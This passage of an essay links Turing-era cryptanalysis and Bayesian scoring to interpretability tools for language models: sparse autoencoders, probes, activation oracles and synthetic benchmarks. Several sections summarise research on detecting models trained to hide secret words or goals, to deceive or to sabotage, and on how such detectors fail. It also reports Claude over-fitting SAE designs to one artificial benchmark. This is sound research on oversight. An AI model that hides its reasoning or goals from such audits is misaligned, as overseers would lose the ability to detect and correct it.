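The Bombe, which the mathematician Alan Turing designed in 1939, carried out this reasoning electrically. It tested all 26 partners at once at each of the 17,576 positions and stopped at any position that survived. A wrong assumption closes a loop by chance about one time in 26. This crib has three independent loops, so about 17,576 × 26 / 26³ = 26 wrong combinations would survive in each wheel order. Gordon Welchman's "diagonal board" made fuller use of the rule that if A's partner is Y, then Y's partner is A. Turing estimated that a crib with ten different letters and three loops would produce 0.42 false stops per wheel order, or about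 25 for all 60 wheel orders. With no loops, he estimated 7,300 per wheel order.

Every surviving setting, including the false ones, turns the ciphertext back into the crib. To find the true setting, analysts decrypted the rest of the message and checked whether it was German.

### Adding up weaker evidence

Most evidence makes a theory more or less likely without settling it. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, explains how to combine such evidence using what he calls the factor principle:

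odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true / probability if it is false)

Turing's example, which uses statistics he admits are invented, calculates the odds that a man died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, as do 2/3 of heart-failure victims and 1/4 of others, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. His father died of heart failure, which multiplies them by 12/5, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which multiplies them by 10. Together, these factors multiply the odds by 64, raising them to 16 to 1.

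A cipher problem can involve thousands of factors, so Turing adds their logarithms instead of multiplying them. A factor f is worth 10 log₁₀ f decibans. The three facts about the dead man score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, and the starting odds score −6. The total is 12.1, which again means about 16 to 1. Adding scores is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the theory is true.

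Turing applies this to the Vigenère cipher, in which the alphabet shifts by amounts that repeat in a cycle. He takes the letters enciphered with the same shift, decodes them using each possible shift, and adds up a score for how common the resulting letters are in English. One shift turns nine letters of his example into C, Q, W, three S's, O, A and V. The S's raise the score, but the Q lowers it by 13 decibans, and the total of −8.5 decibans reduces the odds on that shift to about a seventh of what they were.

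Turing also warns that evidence can strongly favour a theory over chance without favouring it over rival theories that predict the same evidence. In his example, three messages of a new type all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guesses that the chance of a cipher having such a rule is 1 in 5 million, but three such coincidences are so unlikely that the odds still come out at about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He calls this argument partly fallacious because it compares the rule only with pure chance. The letters might be fixed for that day alone, or VG might stand for a common pair such as TH.

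### Making the enemy send a known word

When the British had no crib, they sometimes created one by having the Royal Air Force lay mines in a chosen place. The Germans then reported the mines in Enigma messages that were likely to contain the word for mines and the location. The codebreakers called this gardening, after the air force's slang for minelaying. They could choose a grid reference without the digits that operators sometimes abbreviated, which made the wording easier to predict.

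American analysts used a related trick before the Battle of Midway in 1942. They had read enough Japanese traffic to know that an attack was coming at a place called AF, but AF came from a separate list of location codes that they hadn't recovered. They suspected Midway, so they had the garrison there radio an unencrypted report that its desalination plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of fresh water.

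In Turing's terms, this was strong evidence because the Japanese had little reason to send that message if AF was anywhere else. The water ruse changed one fact and showed which symbol went with it, so it identified only one code group. Gardening gave analysts a stretch of text they could use to find a machine setting that would decrypt a whole day's messages.

### Images that differ in one concept

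Researchers can do something similar to the AF ruse with an SAE by changing one concept in the input and seeing which latents respond. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They don't draw the parallel with the AF ruse, which comes from comparing the two procedures.

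They started with photographs that people had labelled, such as birds labelled by breast pattern. For each label, they looked for the latent, or group of up to three latents, whose activity matched it best. They scored each match with F₁, which combines the fraction of images activating the latents that have the label with the fraction of images with the label that activate the latents.

A latent can match a label well without representing it. A latent for water would match the label "webbed feet" fairly well, because birds with webbed feet often appear on water. To test the matches, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator change one thing in each picture, such as replacing a bird's plain breast with a spotted one while keeping the same bird, pose and background, or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye. If the matches were right,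 the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The response score is the average change in the latents that should switch on minus the average change in those that should switch off, so a perfect score for the bird pictures is 2.

SAEs with untrained weights scored close to zero, as did random activations. Several established measures hardly separated these from trained SAEs, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score. The near-zero scores are progress on the problem Korznikov and colleagues raised about such measures, although their partly trained baselines would be harder than untrained SAEs to distinguish from fully trained ones.

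A higher matching score didn't always come with a higher response score. With TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while the response score peaked early and then fell sharply. For street scenes and other everyday pictures, SAEs with higher matching scores were no more likely to have higher response scores. A latent can therefore match a label across thousands of photographs and still fail to respond when only the labelled thing changes.

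The Japanese needed a way to refer to Midway, so there was a code group for the Americans to find, but a concept that people label may have no SAE latent of its own. Probes trained on the same models as the SAEs predicted the labels much better than any SAE's latents did, so the models held information about these concepts that the SAEs hadn't isolated.

### Learning a direction from labelled inputs

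To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without some property, runs the network on them and records the activation a at one layer. The usual probe estimates the probability p that the property is present as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to give the correct labels high probabilities. The researcher can then apply the probe to unlabeled activations.

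Rearranging the formula gives w·a + b = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each number in the activation adds its own amount to this score, as each letter does in Turing's method. One unit of the probe's score equals 4.3 decibans. Turing took his scores from a count of 1,000 letters of English. A probe's weights come from the labelled examples, so they are only reliable for activations similar to those examples.

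Probes are hard to outperform when the question is known in advance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage by language models, as well as deception that the models don't put into words. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained a much more elaborate decoder on difficult, narrow tasks, but it consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes.

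But a probe can be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to detect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Linear probes identified the word from a copy's activations almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. However, each copy had its own weights, and activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probes might therefore have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word.

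Turing warned about this situation. The probe's accuracy is overwhelming evidence against chance, but it doesn't show whether the probe is detecting the word or identifying the copy, since both would produce the same result. More test data of the same kind wouldn't help. A better test would be to train the probe on some copies and try it on others trained separately to hide the same word.

### Control tasks and causal tests

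When a wrong Enigma setting is tested against a crib, it soon leads to a contradiction in which one letter ends up with two plugboard partners. A probe that has learned the wrong property produces no such contradiction, so researchers have to look for the error, and three kinds of error need different tests.

A flexible probe may simply memorise which words go with which label. To check for this, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which a coin toss assigns each word in the vocabulary a label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 97 percent on real labels and 92 percent on random ones shows much less than one that scores 90 and 55.

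Control tasks don't reveal when a probe has learned a correlated property, because the random labels remove the correlation too. To detect this, the researcher needs examples that have one property without the other, such as birds with webbed feet on dry land. The edited image pairs that Klotz and colleagues made for SAEs would work equally well for probes.

The third problem is information that the network carries but never uses. A layer can pass on a detail of the input that no later layer acts on, and a probe will find it anyway. Finding out whether the network uses the information requires a causal test, in which the researcher changes the activation and observes the output. One option is to remove whatever lies along the probe's direction:

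a′ = a − (w·a / ‖w‖²) w

If w carries the network's information about whether a subject is singular or plural, the network should now make more mistakes with verbs. Removing an equally large component in a random direction should have much less effect; otherwise the damage may have nothing to do with grammar. If removing the component along w changes nothing, the network may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

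A causal test comes closest to what the Bombe did, because it checks a prediction that can turn out false. Its result is less clear-cut, though, because a researcher has to judge whether a rise in verb errors is large enough to count, whereas whether a letter had two partners on the Bombe was a yes-or-no question.

### Training an activation oracle

Each probe answers one question that the researcher chose before training. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed the general version, starting from a copy of the model under study and using three kinds of training data:

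- Questions about hidden instructions. The model has instructions to talk like a pirate, for instance, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, adapted from seven existing datasets.
- Prediction of nearby text. The oracle gets activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. Any text can supply examples, because the answer is already in it.

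The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Only the direction of v matters, because the formula rescales v to the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples. For Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

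Like a probe's labels, the oracle's training answers are closer to cribs than to captured plaintext. Because the answers describe the text, the oracle can also take a shortcut called text inversion, in which it reconstructs the text from the activations and then answers from the text, as any reader could.

To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The answer wasn't in the text, so reconstructing the text couldn't help. The oracles were right about 14 percent of the time for three openly available models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the open models scored about 5 percent. The scores are low, but they show that the oracles read something beyond the prompt. Oracles also did better than earlier interpretability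 tools at extracting secrets from models trained to keep them.

They do better on simple properties of a text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the same procedure to train an oracle for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. On types of yes-or-no questions left out of training, the oracle was right 93 percent of the time about a text's language, 85 percent about the topic of a news story and 84 percent about singular and plural, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

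Newer procedures change both the questions and the activations. Bauer and colleagues found that the original question set encouraged vague answers, partly because the activations often didn't contain the answers. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is chance. They describe the gains in ability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that takes activations from every layer of the model at once, instead of one layer at a time as the original did.

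### How much an answer is worth

An oracle gives an answer even when the activations don't contain the information. Karvonen and colleagues say that theirs often guesses wrong, because its training never taught it to express uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested several ways of measuring an oracle's confidence in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They asked four oracles 6,000 questions each per method, about models that each hid one of 20 secret words. Without the activations, an oracle could be right at most one time in 20.

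In the table, "free answer" means that the oracle could write any answer, and "choice" means that the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each of the 20 words and took the most probable. The last two columns give the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Stated" confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked.

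| Model | Free answer correct | Choice correct | Stated confidence | Confidence from choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. When an oracle's free answer was wrong, it was usually something like "secret" or "password", or blank, rather than one of the 20 listed words. Scoring the listed words recovered the right one in a third to a half of these cases. The most confident half of the answers chosen by scoring were right at least 90% of the time.

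Supplying the possible answers is much like testing a crib, and it works better than asking an open question for a similar reason, since checking a guess needs less information than producing one. With 20 equally likely words, the odds on each start at 1 to 19. If a well-calibrated oracle then gives one word a probability of 90 percent, its odds have risen to 9 to 1, so the activations have contributed about 22 decibans on Turing's scale. Turing's warning applies here too, because the method picks a word from the list even when the true word isn't on it. Torrielli and colleagues call auditing without a list the hardest and most important case, since an auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know what it might be.

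Training can also make an oracle worse at finding the information an auditor wants. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on activations from a model with a secret word to become a specialist in that model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on copies with other secrets did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35 percent. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information reached the oracle but not its answers. One possible reason is that the word was present throughout training, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. The effect was smaller with models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

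### What could contradict an oracle

The Bombe could reject a setting because, on every Enigma, each letter had one plugboard partner and kept it for the whole message. No comparable rule limits the answers an oracle can give about an activation, so researchers have to find other ways to catch its mistakes.

One way to check an oracle's answer is to ask the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle named the right secret word in 47 percent of cases. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94 percent of the answers were right, but this meant discarding four-fifths of the cases. Disagreement shows that some answers are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because an oracle could make the same mistake every time.

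*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) breaks a description of an activation into separate claims and checks each against the original text. This can expose invented details. But the main reason to read activations is to learn what the model infers or intends, and the check is less useful for claims of that kind because they can be true of the model even when nothing in the text supports them.

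Researchers can also count how often a method names something that isn't there. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports such counts for plain-language descriptions of models that each had a particular hidden word. Most wrong words were rare, but for one model family, "book" appeared in 40 percent of descriptions of models with a different hidden word. Even if every description of the "book" model mentioned it, a mention would raise the odds that "book" was the hidden word by a factor of only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, or 4 decibans, which is weak evidence however confident the description sounds.

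A second method can check the first if it makes different errors. *Telling FIBS* used an oracle to re-examine cases where a model denied having a hidden goal. The oracle read all 64 layers of the model, while the probe read six. But if both were responding to the same superficial cue, treating their agreement as two pieces of evidence would count the same evidence twice, which is why Turing's scores require independence.

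In interpretability, the closest equivalent to a cryptanalytic contradiction is a failed intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for testing by intervention, using plain-language descriptions like those Anthropic trained models to produce. If part of a description is enough to rebuild the activation, the rest can be false without lowering the score. Changing the activation tests whether the description is accurate. For example, suppose an oracle's description is that the model takes the user for a doctor. If the description is accurate, altering that part of the activation should make the model's replies less technical.

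If the replies stay the same, the oracle may be wrong, the model may not use the information, or the researcher may have altered the wrong part. Codebreakers also had to work out the cause when the Bombe rejected every setting, since the crib itself might have been wrong. They could try another crib, and once they had the right setting, the rest of the message decrypted into German. Researchers, however, have to check an oracle's answers one at a time, like entries in a codebook.

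## Artificial data with planted features

Researchers can check a tool's answers if they make the activations themselves by choosing some features and adding them together. Cryptographers test their own programs in a similar way.

### Known-answer tests

A programmer who has written a Caesar cipher with a shift of three can check that it turns "cab" into "FDE". But a program that doesn't wrap around from Z to A would also pass this test, even though it would fail on "xyz", which should become "ABC". A good list of tests therefore includes awkward cases like this one.

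NIST, the US standards agency, and the Canadian government set up the *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* in 1995, which runs formal tests of this kind. Its server sends inputs to a program and checks the outputs, without NIST seeing the program itself. A product must pass these tests to be certified, but the rest of the product must also meet security requirements. NIST has also published known answers for AES, a standard modern cipher, so that programmers can check their work informally.

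These tests are useful because they check the same program that later encrypts real messages. But a researcher who tests an SAE on artificial activations then discards it and trains another on a real model's activations, so the test checks only the training procedure.

The test shows whether the procedure can find the right answer when there is one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the theorems about sparsity can settle this for a real model only if its activations meet the theorems' assumptions or a further result covers the cases where they don't.

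In interpretability, the approach goes back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on invented features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. That year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge also tested SAEs on artificial activations and measured how close each true feature was to the nearest latent.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Many later studies built their own artificial data, often with fewer than ten features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argued that these datasets were too small and too different from one another for comparing SAE designs. Their standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random unit vector, which they adjust slightly to reduce overlap. On average, a feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature it overlaps most.

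A program makes each activation in five steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a bell curve. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
2. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be. The intended frequencies range from 40 percent of activations to 1 in 2,000.
3. Each firing feature gets a random strength, typically 4 or 5.
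4. The program applies a hierarchy. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of each parent can fire. "Golden retriever" might be a child of "dog", which is a child of "animal". A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger.
5. It adds everything up.

The last step is the formula

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

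Here d is a feature's direction, c is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are active at once.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. Training each SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. They used fewer latents than features because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

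### Two ways to score a latent

Because the true features are known, two scores can measure recovery directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the latents point in the right directions. A program pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and then takes the average over the n pairs:

MCC = (|w₁·d₁| + |w₂·d₂| + … + |wₙ·dₙ|) / n

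Here w is the latent's direction and d is the direction of the feature paired with it. Despite its name, the score is an average of cosine similarities.

F₁, the score that Klotz and colleagues used to match latents with labels, measures whether a latent fires at the right times. With precision P (the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present) and recall R (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches), the formula is

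F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a feature occurs in 100 activations, and a latent fires in 90 of those and in 30 others. The latent's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F₁ is 0.82. The benchmark compares each latent with the feature closest to it in direction and averages the results.

### How a perfect reconstruction can be wrong

An example with two features shows why both scores are needed. Let "dog" be the direction (1, 0) and "golden retriever" the direction (0, 1). Golden retrievers are dogs, so the second feature fires only when the first does. If each feature has strength 1 whenever it fires, golden retrievers produce the activation (1, 1) and other dogs produce (1, 0).

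An SAE with the correct dictionary needs two latents for a golden retriever, with a total strength of 2. If the second latent instead pointed along (0.707, 0.707), the SAE could reconstruct both activations using one latent for each, and a golden retriever would need a strength of only 1.41. Both dictionaries give perfect reconstructions, but the wrong one has a lower sparsity penalty, so it has the lower training loss.

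The wrong dictionary has a fairly high MCC of (1 + 0.707)/2, or about 0.85, even though the latent that points exactly along "dog" fires for every dog except golden retrievers. If half of the dogs are golden retrievers, that latent has a recall of 0.5 and an F₁ of 0.67. The blended latent fires exactly when there is a golden retriever, so it has an F₁ of 1 as a golden retriever detector, despite its imperfect direction. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the golden retriever latent has absorbed part of the dog feature.

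English spelling has a similar pattern: Q is almost always followed by U, but U often appears without Q. A codebreaker who treated QU as a single letter would read messages correctly and use fewer symbols, but would be wrong about where U occurs.

If the only dogs the model ever saw were golden retrievers, every activation would lie on one line, and nothing in the data would show that there were two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

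### Results on the benchmark

Matryoshka, the best of the five SAE designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, reached an F₁ of only about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels, which the SAEs did not have, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each probe detects a feature with one direction and a threshold, much as a latent in most SAEs does, so the activations contain the information in a form that a latent could use.

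Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision, and no setting gave good results on both. Matryoshka had the best directions and detection despite relatively poor reconstruction.

Matching Pursuit explained more variance than any other design, but its latents matched the true features poorly. It picks latents one at a time, at each step finding the latent whose direction w best fits the remaining part r of the activation and subtracting that latent's contribution to leave r − (w·r)w.

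To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping all 16,384 features. Fewer dimensions make the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs reconstructed activations less accurately, as expected. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them more accurately and would have ranked best on reconstruction alone, but its MCC and F₁ fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap. When thousands of directions overlap, several wrong ones can add up to nearly the right sum, and a search that corrects itself at each step is good at finding them.

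### Testing the tests

Researchers can also use planted features to test the measures they use on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of such measures. One part of the audit used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and a perfect SAE built from the true features. Chanin made artificial versions of three SAEBench measures and checked whether they ranked the trained SAEs in the same order as MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

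Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents, did reasonably well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks whose features were common enough for the SAEs to learn. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Spurious correlation removal did worse. On real models, this measure starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The researcher switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The artificial version uses two planted features in place of profession and gender. With the usual ten latents switched off, the measure's correlation with MCC was 0.65, yet the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Since the perfect SAE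 is right by construction, the measure must be ranking some SAEs wrongly. With 500 latents switched off, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. One possible reason is that a good SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, and switching off hundreds more destroys useful information.

The third measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves related concepts unaffected. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). For features that the SAEs were too small to include, the correlation was 0.42, though there should have been none.

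SAEBench also scores both plain-language descriptions of latents and edits to a model's factual answers. Chanin couldn't test these measures on planted features, because they have no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit. Instead, Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its directions, so that each latent still fired on the same inputs but had the wrong direction.

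| | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Sparse probing and descriptions depend only on when latents fire, so they can't detect wrong directions. This helps explain why SAEs with frozen random directions did so well on both in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The editing test uses the directions, and the shuffled SAE failed it.

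How well a measure does in tests with planted features depends partly on the artificial data. When Chanin repeated the analysis on three variants of the dataset, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though these numbers are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs. Evidence against that measure and targeted probe perturbation also comes from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. When many latents were switched off, both scores fell as training continued, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

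### Which design recovers features best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first. Korznikov and colleagues, whose own artificial data had favoured TopK, ran four designs on SynthSAEBench and ranked Matryoshka last. Their results give the average similarity between true and learned features, with either 20 or 100 latents active at a time:

| | Similarity, 20 active | Similarity, 100 active | Variance explained, 100 active |
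|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The two studies conflict on Matryoshka but not on TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test. Several differences could explain the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own data, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted theirs for the benchmark. They found that many Matryoshka latents stopped firing when few could be active at once, and they changed the training to revive them. The scores also differ. MCC pairs each latent with a different feature, while Korznikov and colleagues take the closest match each time, so the same one can count repeatedly. Nobody has yet compared all the designs with the same settings and score.

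The ranking may also depend on the data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested SAEs on 16 artificial datasets with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. They varied the number of features and how unequal the features' frequencies were. Recovery was generally good with few features of similar frequency, and fell sharply as the number of features or the inequality grew. Choi and colleagues suggest that this may be why some earlier studies reported success and others failure. The table gives the average similarity after one-to-one pairing when all the features were equally common:

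| True features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Here the old ReLU design beat TopK, which did little better than random directions on the largest dictionary. Yet TopK had recovered nearly all the equally common features in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, which had twice as many features per dimension. The theoretical condition for recovery doesn't explain the difference either, since by that condition recovery should have been easier here. If we ignore the unknown constant, K log(N/K) is about 320 for the largest dictionary, well below the 768 dimensions, whereas their data were right at the limit.

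One possible explanation is the amount of training. Choi and colleagues trained each SAE on five passes through a million activations, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million. But a million activations were enough for another method Choi and colleagues tested, which recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 datasets. It replaces the SAE's encoder with a search that finds the best sparse set of strengths for each activation separately, by repeated small corrections. It then re-estimates those strengths without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty tends to make them too small. It also discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

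This seems to conflict with what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded from Matching Pursuit, that a more powerful encoder finds ways to reconstruct activations without finding the features. But Matching Pursuit commits to one latent at a time, while the method of Choi and colleagues adjusts all the strengths together under a sparsity penalty. The data also differ, because features in the datasets of Choi and colleagues fire independently, so training doesn't reward an SAE for merging a parent feature such as "dog" with a child such as "golden retriever". Running the new method on SynthSAEBench would show whether it can handle a hierarchy.

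Across their datasets, SAEs that agreed more closely between training runs also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests researchers could use agreement between runs as a sign of correctness on real models, where they can't measure correctness directly. But in the example with dogs, the wrong dictionary has the lower loss, so well-trained SAEs should all agree on it.

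### What a pass or a failure is worth

SynthSAEBench assumes that features are directions and that activations are sums of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes failure on the benchmark more informative than success. SAEs are designed for exactly this kind of data, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, whose activations may fit the assumptions less well. A design that succeeds may still fail on a real model for reasons that the benchmark leaves out.

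By Turing's factor principle, the argument depends on how often designs that work on real models pass the artificial test and how often designs that don't work pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second would pass. A pass multiplies the odds that a design works by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 (2 decibans). A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth (−9 decibans). Failure is then much stronger evidence than success, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say.

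Suppose instead that the artificial data are harder than real activations, so that only 50 percent of the designs that work pass, along with 20 percent of those that don't. A pass then gives 4 decibans of evidence that a design works, and a failure gives only 2 decibans against it. The argument therefore requires the artificial problem to be easier than the real one in every way that matters, and linear features alone don't guarantee that.

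The benchmark may well be harder in one respect, which is how much its features overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an overlap of 0.15 to match that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They also calculate that even ten trillion random directions would overlap less in a model with 6,000 dimensions. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features real models have or how strongly those features are correlated.

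Making the data more realistic does not always make the problem harder. Korznikov and colleagues wrote that a more realistic setting than theirs "would only increase the difficulty", but in their own tests, three of the four designs recovered more features when the frequencies were realistically uneven, and only TopK recovered fewer.

As further evidence that results on the benchmark are relevant to real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to several patterns that appear in both, including Matryoshka's high scores despite poor reconstruction and the advantage of probes over SAEs. This does support their view, but it is partly circular because some of those patterns come from SAEBench scores, and Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to argue that two of the SAEBench measures are unreliable.

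*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gives more direct evidence that success can mislead. In it, one of the benchmark's creators describes telling Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on the benchmark. Within about two days, and with occasional hints, Claude raised the best F₁ from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes, and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. In one of its changes, which came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, the SAE makes a first guess at which latents are active, subtracts their contribution from the activation, and uses what is left to correct the guess. A single correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but followed the true features less closely, much as Matching Pursuit had.

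According to the post, this change "seems to break on LLMs" at the strength that worked best on the benchmark. With weaker corrections, the SAEBench scores were too noisy to tell whether it helped. The author suspects that Claude over-optimised for one artificial model. A commenter reported that Claude agents working on the same task had found another method with an F₁ of 0.989, higher than the probes' score, but the commenter hadn't tried it on a real model.

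An F₁ of 0.88 had looked like the most an SAE could achieve on this data, but Claude closed the gap with the probes by making a few changes to the encoder and the training. The original result was therefore much stronger evidence against the particular designs and training methods used than against SAEs in general. The latents' directions proved harder to improve than their firing. When the post's author supplied the true strengths of 4,096 features and trained only the directions, the MCC reached only about 0.87. Even with perfect detection, minimising the reconstruction error pulled the latents away from the true features, presumably because they had to compensate for the 12,288 features left out.

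The author planned to test future designs on artificial models with different correlations, hierarchies and frequencies. A commenter suggested having a second Claude search for artificial models on which a new design fails. This would add awkward cases to the benchmark, like those already included in known-answer tests for ciphers.

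## Networks built around a known program

The planted features in SynthSAEBench show which variables an activation contains, but not how a network would use them. To test tools that explain computation, researchers build networks that carry out a program they chose. Because they wrote the program, which no one does for an ordinary language model, they know each step, the order of the steps and the part of the network responsible for each.

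### A program that counts x's

Most language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers contain heads, which move information between positions by taking weighted averages. These layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time.

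Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x's. The program has three lines:

1. *is_x*: give each position a 1 if its letter is x, and a 0 otherwise.
2. *prevs*: for each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. *frac_prevs*: average *is_x* over the selected positions.

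Tracr turns the first line into an MLP, because it concerns one position at a time. The other two lines become a single attention head. On the input "xacx", the network does the following:

| Layer | Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | | | | |
| MLP 1 | Writes *is_x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | Writes *frac_prevs* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | None | | | | |

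The head in the second attention layer gives equal weight to the selected positions and almost none to the rest, so at the third position it computes (1 + 0 + 0)/3. The two idle layers exist only because Tracr's transformers always start with attention and pair each attention layer with an MLP.

The residual stream has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold *is_x* and *frac_prevs*. A probe for the letter x would succeed even before MLP 1 had run, because the input already records which letter is at each position. The attention head reads the copy that MLP 1 writes instead of the original record, but a researcher who knew only the features could not tell which of the two it reads.

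### Giving the program more natural weights

Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret because Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, sets most weights to zero, and avoids superposition. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on such networks a minimum bar for interpretability methods.

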